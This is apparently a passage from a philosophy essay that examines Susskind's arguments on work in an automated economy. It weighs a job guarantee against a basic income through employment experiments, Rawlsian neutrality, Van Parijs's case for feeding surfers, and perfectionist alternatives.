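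The CBI may not differ in kind from a job guarantee. If work means paid work, as it does in the 2023 paper, caring for a neighbour in return for an income looks much like a job. The practical difference is that the CBI can pay people for what they already do. If Anna looks after her grandchildren all day, a CBI could count this as her contribution, while a guaranteed job in the library would take her away from them. The CBI is therefore a compromise between the two schemes the paper compares, and it is a pity that Susskind does not mention it there.

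### A job compared with the same money

The best way to find out what a job adds to an income is to give some people a job and others the same money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), randomly dividing 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups for eight weeks. One group received 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering short surveys. Another earned the same amount on average by working about three days a week. A control group received 50 taka for the surveys.

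The researchers created the job for the experiment. Four times a day, workers walked around their part of the camp and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the information to improve services.

Compared with the control group, the workers improved by 0.21 on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. The cash group improved by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70 per cent were willing to work it unpaid, and more than half preferred unpaid work to answering a short survey for 200 taka, roughly what the average participant had in savings.

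This is strong evidence that a job can do people good apart from its pay, even if the job was invented for that purpose. It also bears on Susskind's suspicion that people miss work only because they live in societies organised around it. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, so being out of work was normal in the camps, yet people still benefited from a job.

It is less clear that the workers gained meaning. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that they benefited from company or from serving the community. Giving some of them a calendar of their working days, to add structure, made no difference either. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. This was mainly true of men, who felt less valuable if they received only cash, while women felt more valuable with either a job or cash alone. Men in this community traditionally provide for their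 families, and a job lets them do so in the expected way. If that expectation faded in a society with little work, much of the benefit might disappear too.

The experiment tested neither a basic income nor a job guarantee. Eight weeks of cash is too short for anyone to build a different life, and refugees who have fled mass killing and cannot leave their camps have few ways to build one. The job was part-time and undemanding, and only a few people could get it. The researchers warn against applying the results to other settings.

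The refugees in the camp had good reason to believe that someone needed their records. But under a job guarantee in a highly automated economy, Anna may know that software could keep the library's records for almost nothing, and that the state employs her because it thinks she needs a job. She might feel about her filing as people in the Lego experiment felt about building figures for someone to destroy. Guaranteed jobs would be more convincing where it matters that a human does the work, as in keeping lonely people company.

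### People whose lives were formed by work

The argument for a basic income relies on people finding meaning outside work. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts Susskind's view that the link between work and meaning is contingent, but objects that other sources of meaning may be out of reach for people who lose their jobs. People build up commitments over many years and cannot replace them at will. For example, joining a local choir would not replace the life of a lorry driver who has spent years on the road and thinks of himself as a driver, and he may have neither the skill to sing nor any wish to learn. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He thinks a basic income is probably necessary but cannot make up for this kind of loss.

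The loss is worse while most other people still have jobs, because they treat a job as a sign that someone is doing their share. Scripter cites Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who argue that employers provide the organisation and equipment people need to contribute on a large scale. A surgeon without a hospital, for example, cannot carry on as a volunteer at home. This practical obstacle would remain for a generation that had never known paid work, unless unpaid organisations provided these things instead.

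Susskind has a good reply to the rest of Scripter's objection. Scripter limits it to the transition, before a society without work has matured, while Susskind's claim that people could find meaning elsewhere is mainly about what comes after. The objection also does not favour a job guarantee. Neither a guaranteed job nor a basic income would give the driver back his old work, and if he cannot become a singer because of who he is, he may not be able to become a library clerk either. Susskind made this last point himself when he described men who stay unemployed because the available jobs do not fit their identity.

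But the transition could last for the rest of the driver's life. In a 2021 *Boston Review* debate with Susskind, Acemoglu replied that it would be imprudent to assume that most of the current generation, or perhaps even the next, could adapt smoothly to life without work. How serious this problem is depends largely on how fast automation happens. If it takes forty years, most drivers can retire as drivers, and their children can prepare for something else. If it takes five or ten, as technology companies' forecasts for AGI suggest it might, many people will have to start again in middle age, and a basic income will help them more with the rent than with the loss of identity.

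## Can the state stay neutral about the good life?

A government that gives Anna a library job to restore her sense of purpose is acting on a view about how people should live. Many liberals think the state should not do this. *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (Kymlicka, 1989) describes their principle that the state should neither reward nor punish people for their idea of a good life, but should provide a framework in which people with conflicting ideas can each pursue their own. A neutral state can still punish theft and tax the rich, because these policies concern what people owe one another, not what each person should live for.

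### Why Rawls left meaningful work off his list

The liberal philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people want meaningful work, and that nobody in a just society need choose between "monotonous and routine occupations". Yet he left such work off his list of primary goods, the things any citizen needs whatever her aims, such as income and basic liberties. Painters and surgeons both need money, but a demanding career is of little use to someone who wants to spend her life in prayer. As Hsieh (2008) explains in *Justice in Production*, Rawls did not want society's basic institutions to depend on one view of human flourishing.

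Susskind argues that Rawls could leave meaningful work to individual choice only because he assumed the labour market would offer enough varied work to choose from. Susskind finds the same assumption in Robert Nozick, a libertarian who disagreed with Rawls about most questions of economic justice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described workers who accept lower wages in return for more meaningful jobs, which they can do only if they have at least two jobs to choose from.

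Rawls did consider what should happen if the market failed. In a 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, he called for society to act as "employer of last resort", because people without the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to society. Susskind presents this as a later concern, but Udell (2016), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, shows that it was an old one. Rawls had already written in *A Theory of Justice* that in a just society anyone who wants to work will be able to. But he made only occasional remarks on the subject, never added a principle of full employment to his theory, and did not explain how a neutral state could choose which jobs to create.

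### The dilemma

Susskind's theoretical argument starts from this gap:

1. A neutral state lets people choose between kinds of work, and between work and other activities, and relies on the labour market to supply the jobs.
2. If machines do most tasks, the market will permanently stop supplying enough varied work for this choice to be real.
3. The state must then either create work or not create it.
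4. If it creates work, it favours work, and especially the kinds of work it creates, over other ways of life.
5. If it does not, it favours family, community, politics and other sources of value over work.
6. So the state cannot be neutral whatever it does.

Susskind allows one exception to the fourth step. The state might preserve people's choices if it created jobs as varied as those the market used to offer, but he doubts that it could.

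Susskind also makes the practical argument that governments already have to make judgements about the good life in three areas. The first is the quality of work. In 2017 *Good Work*, an independent report for the British government, urged it to pay attention to the quality of jobs as well as their number, and a government that wants work to be meaningful must decide what makes it so. The second is the balance between work and leisure. Susskind thinks that choosing a job guarantee over a basic income treats work as more meaningful than leisure, and that choosing a basic income treats leisure as more meaningful.

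The third area is leisure. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind proposed a public policy for leisure and pointed out that Britain already had something like one. A government department encouraged all children to learn to swim and ride a bike, and many museums were free. These examples make the book's proposal look less strange, but in the paper they become a problem for liberals, because free museums favour people who like museums over people who would rather play computer games. This matters more if leisure fills most of the week. Goldstraw (2024), in *Establishing a Political Claim to Leisure*, notes that liberal states often legislate on leisure, from public parks to sporting events, but liberal theorists rarely ask when such legislation is justified.

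### Effects and reasons

An obvious reply is that no state has ever been neutral in this sense. Susskind answers it with a distinction between strong and weak neutrality, which he takes from Kymlicka and Joseph Raz. Strong neutrality requires policy to help or hinder different ways of life equally. Weak neutrality allows unequal effects, but forbids the state from adopting a policy in order to favour a way of life.

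Pensions, for example, encourage people to take much of their leisure at the end of their lives. This is probably a side effect of providing retired people with an income, not the result of a belief that old age is the best time for leisure. The American tax system treats investment in capital more favourably than investment in labour, which may encourage automation, but its designers were probably trying to raise revenue efficiently. Both policies breach strong neutrality but respect weak neutrality.

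Susskind argues that AI will make weak neutrality infeasible as well. As work changes and leisure expands, governments will find it harder to justify a policy without answering questions about the good life. He again uses the choice between a basic income and a job guarantee as his example.

The distinction also exposes a weakness in his theoretical dilemma. The same policy can be weakly neutral or not, depending on the reason for it.

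| Policy | Reason | Strong neutrality | Weak neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed jobs | They would cost more than they produce | Breached | Respected |
| No guaranteed jobs | Leisure is a better way to live | Breached | Breached |
| Guaranteed jobs | Hospitals need more staff | Breached | Respected |
| Guaranteed jobs | Work is part of a good life | Breached | Breached |

A government that refuses to create jobs because they are poor value for money takes no position on whether work is better than gardening. The fifth step of the dilemma therefore holds only for strong neutrality. The same is true of the fourth step if the state has an ordinary reason to create the jobs. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, reports that most prominent defenders of neutrality mean neutrality of justification, so the dilemma as Susskind states it does not apply to them. Although the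 dilemma does count against strong neutrality, pensions do too.

Susskind could repair the argument with a point that Lowry takes from Michael Pendlebury, who doubts that a policy's justification can be judged entirely apart from its effects. If a policy harms a group, its members may reasonably find the official justification less convincing. Suppose the government tells an unemployed lorry driver that guaranteed jobs are poor value for money, and then spends the savings on museums he never visits. He may well ask why only his way of life has to be good value for money. The government now needs a better reason than it would if the policy did him no harm, though it may still find a neutral one.

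### Feeding the surfers

Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher and leading advocate of basic income, denies that the policy ranks leisure above work. His argument began as a reply to Rawls. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023) recounts that Rawls had written in a footnote that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and have no claim to public funds. Van Parijs (1991) took the opposite view in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*. He wants to give the people with the least real freedom as much of it as possible. Real freedom means having both the resources and the legal right to do what one might want to do.

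Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, explain why this leads to a basic income. They argue that most income in rich countries is a gift, largely from earlier generations, and that everyone should share it because today's workers did not create it. Robert van der Veen and Loek Groot object that the state could share it in other ways, such as packages that combine an income with a job anyone can do. Van Parijs and Vanderborght agree, and add that the state could also pay people according to how often they pray or jump on one foot. Each scheme would offer the poorest some option that the others lack, so real freedom alone does not settle the choice between them. Van Parijs and Vanderborght prefer an unconditional payment because it does not rely on any particular conception of the good life.

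This is a direct counterexample to Susskind's claim that nobody can make a full case for a basic income without a view of the good life. The payment may help surfers more than it helps people who love their jobs, but the case for it relies on a theory of justice, not on ranking surfing above work. People may reject that theory for other reasons.

A basic income also helps some people to work. Van Parijs pointed out in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that people with a secure income can work part-time, become self-employed or accept lower pay for a job they value. This bears on the second step of Susskind's dilemma, because if an automated economy still had jobs for people, but at wages too low to live on, a basic income would let them take those jobs. Their choice of work would shrink less than he assumes, unless employers had no use for human labour at any wage.

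Van Parijs's own position is not entirely neutral. *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum, 2011) examines his wish to combine the basic income with a publicly enforced work ethos, which would lead people to work more at a given tax rate. It is hard to see how a state can stay neutral between working and surfing while it encourages people to disapprove of surfers. Automation would ease this problem by making tax revenue depend less on how much people work.

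It would also strengthen Andrew Levine's related argument for a right not to work, which the philosopher John Danaher has laid out step by step for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Levine holds that the state should tolerate, and if possible facilitate, any way of life that does not unfairly deprive others of theirs, and that a life of leisure can meet this condition. Today the surfer's critics can reply that other people have to work to pay for him. That complaint would be weaker if most of the tax came from the owners of machines.

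In 2019 Van Parijs and Vanderborght stressed that their case did not depend on robots suddenly putting tens of millions of people out of work. In a June 2026 interview in Le Monde, however (*Pour éviter que l’IA ne crée de l’exclusion*), Van Parijs said that nobody seemed to expect growth to make up for the jobs lost to automation and AI. He wants to combine a basic income with lifelong training so that people can reduce their hours or take a break to retrain before they are shut out of the labour market, which would make the basic income partly a way to keep them in work.

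### Neutral reasons to guarantee a job

Susskind acknowledges that several philosophers, including Jeffrey Moriarty and Nien-hê Hsieh, have found a place for meaningful work in Rawls's theory. One argument relies on self-respect. Rawls counted the social conditions for self-respect among the primary goods, because people who think their plans are worthless, or doubt they can carry them out, will struggle to pursue any idea of a good life. If joblessness destroys self-respect, the state can offer jobs for the same neutral reason it protects incomes. Althorpe develops this argument without claiming that work is part of the best life. He argues that through meaningful work people contribute to others, and so take part in society as equal members of a system of cooperation.

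The argument may not hold in the world Susskind has in mind. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns use "work" broadly, for both paid jobs and unpaid work that meets other people's needs. They argue that work provides most of its benefits, including community and a sense of meaning, mainly because people spend so much time on it, and that other activities could provide them too. The exception is contributing to society, which by their definition is what makes an activity count as work. But if machines did most of what people need, society would no longer be a system in which everyone has to do their share, and self-respect might no longer depend on contributing. Self-respect is therefore a better reason for guaranteed jobs during the transition than after it.

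Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect one large exception. They doubt that machines can give an old man the sympathy and attention of someone who cares about him, even if machines can feed and wash him. A state that paid people to give that sympathy and attention would have a neutral reason, namely that old people need care.

Fair opportunity is a less promising basis for a job guarantee. Rawls's principle says that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same chance of getting a desirable position, whatever their social background. It governs competition for existing jobs, so it could be satisfied even if there were none. One could argue that the state should create more work because the principle matters for people's self-realisation through work. But Loi (2013), in *Taking Self-Realization Seriously*, disputes that self-realisation can justify the priority Rawls gives to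 opportunity over income.

Hsieh argues that neutrality itself may require the state to ensure that people have a reasonable option of something better than narrow, routine work. If the economy offers only such jobs, a state that leaves things as they are is promoting that kind of work. Susskind also thinks that inaction can breach neutrality, but he concludes that neutrality is impossible. Hsieh deliberately sets aside the question of a job guarantee. The state might meet his requirement through education, by making sure that some jobs are meaningful, or with a basic income that lets people refuse jobs that aren't.

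### Would offering both schemes help?

If the state combined the two schemes, it would no longer have to choose between workers and surfers. Such a policy fits a third conception of neutrality that Zellentin (2009) discusses in *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept*, equality of opportunity, which holds that different ways of life should be equally open to people.

Equal opportunity costs money, though. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that supervising and equipping a guaranteed job costs 4,000 a year, and that nobody needs the records Anna keeps. The state is then spending 4,000 on her wish to work and nothing on her neighbour's wish to paint, even if it pays her no wage beyond the basic income. It could treat them equally by giving each of them 4,000, which Anna could spend on a place in the library and her neighbour on a studio. This is close to Patten's view, which judges neutrality by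 how much the state helps rival ways of life, not by its intentions or by how those ways of life fare.

But Anna would then be paying to go to work. If she valued her old job because someone needed her enough to pay her, the guaranteed job would in effect be a hobby she pays for, and equal treatment would remove what the guarantee was meant to preserve. The problem disappears if her work is worth what it costs, as it might be if she looked after the old man.

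Offering both schemes could therefore satisfy weak neutrality, and would come closer to equal opportunity than either scheme alone. It would not satisfy strong neutrality, and officials would still have to decide which jobs to offer.

### Whose preferences?

Liberals answer difficulties like this last one by arguing that the state can respond to what people want without endorsing it. A council may build tennis courts because many residents want to play, without believing that tennis is a noble way to spend time. The state could likewise offer the jobs that people ask for.

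Liberals can also regulate the quality of work without deciding what makes a life meaningful. Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, argues that they should reinterpret worries about domination and alienation at work instead of dismissing them. They would judge AI by its effect on what Rawls called the moral powers, the capacities to act justly and to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life. Adina Schwartz, whose work Hsieh discusses, described one possible mechanism when she argued that mindless jobs make people less able to plan the rest of their lives. That causal claim needs evidence, but if it is true, a state could restrict such jobs to protect people's freedom outside work.

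Susskind's best reply is that people now form their wishes in a society organised around work. A government that redesigns schools for children who may never have a job cannot simply ask what those children will want as adults, because their schooling will help to form those wishes. It can teach skills useful in many kinds of life, such as reading, but school hours are limited, and at some point it must choose between more music and more programming. So neutrality does become harder as work recedes, which is part of Susskind's claim, but he has not shown that it becomes impossible.

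Susskind's description of the public debate is better supported. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, finds that ideas about the nature of work and its effect on well-being shape the visions of both mainstream economists and writers who look forward to a "post-work" society. But weak neutrality limits only the reasons the state can act on, and leaves economists and voters free to argue from any ideal they like.

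### Would it matter if neutrality failed?

*Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* defines perfectionism as the view that the state may, and sometimes must, promote some ways of life over others. For perfectionists, Susskind's dilemma shows only that governments must judge which ways of life to promote. Joseph Raz, the best-known liberal perfectionist, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people need a range of worthwhile options to lead autonomous lives, and that the state should help to provide them. A government that followed Raz would not have to rank work above leisure. It could support good jobs, choirs and sports clubs as worthwhile options, and decline to pay for pointless work such as unnecessary filing.

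The main objection to perfectionism is that officials may judge badly. They have jobs themselves, and Susskind points out how hard it is for people whose lives revolve around work to imagine life without it. Their mistakes would also be more dangerous in a highly automated economy. Today someone who disagrees with the official view of a good life can usually earn a living and ignore it, but this is much harder if the state provides her income.

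*Liberalism Forever* (2026), which is about the far future in general rather than work, argues for adapting existing liberal institutions. It warns that some newer proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. A state that paid people to live well would run the same risk. An unconditional basic income offers some protection because officials could not withhold it from people whose way of life they disliked.
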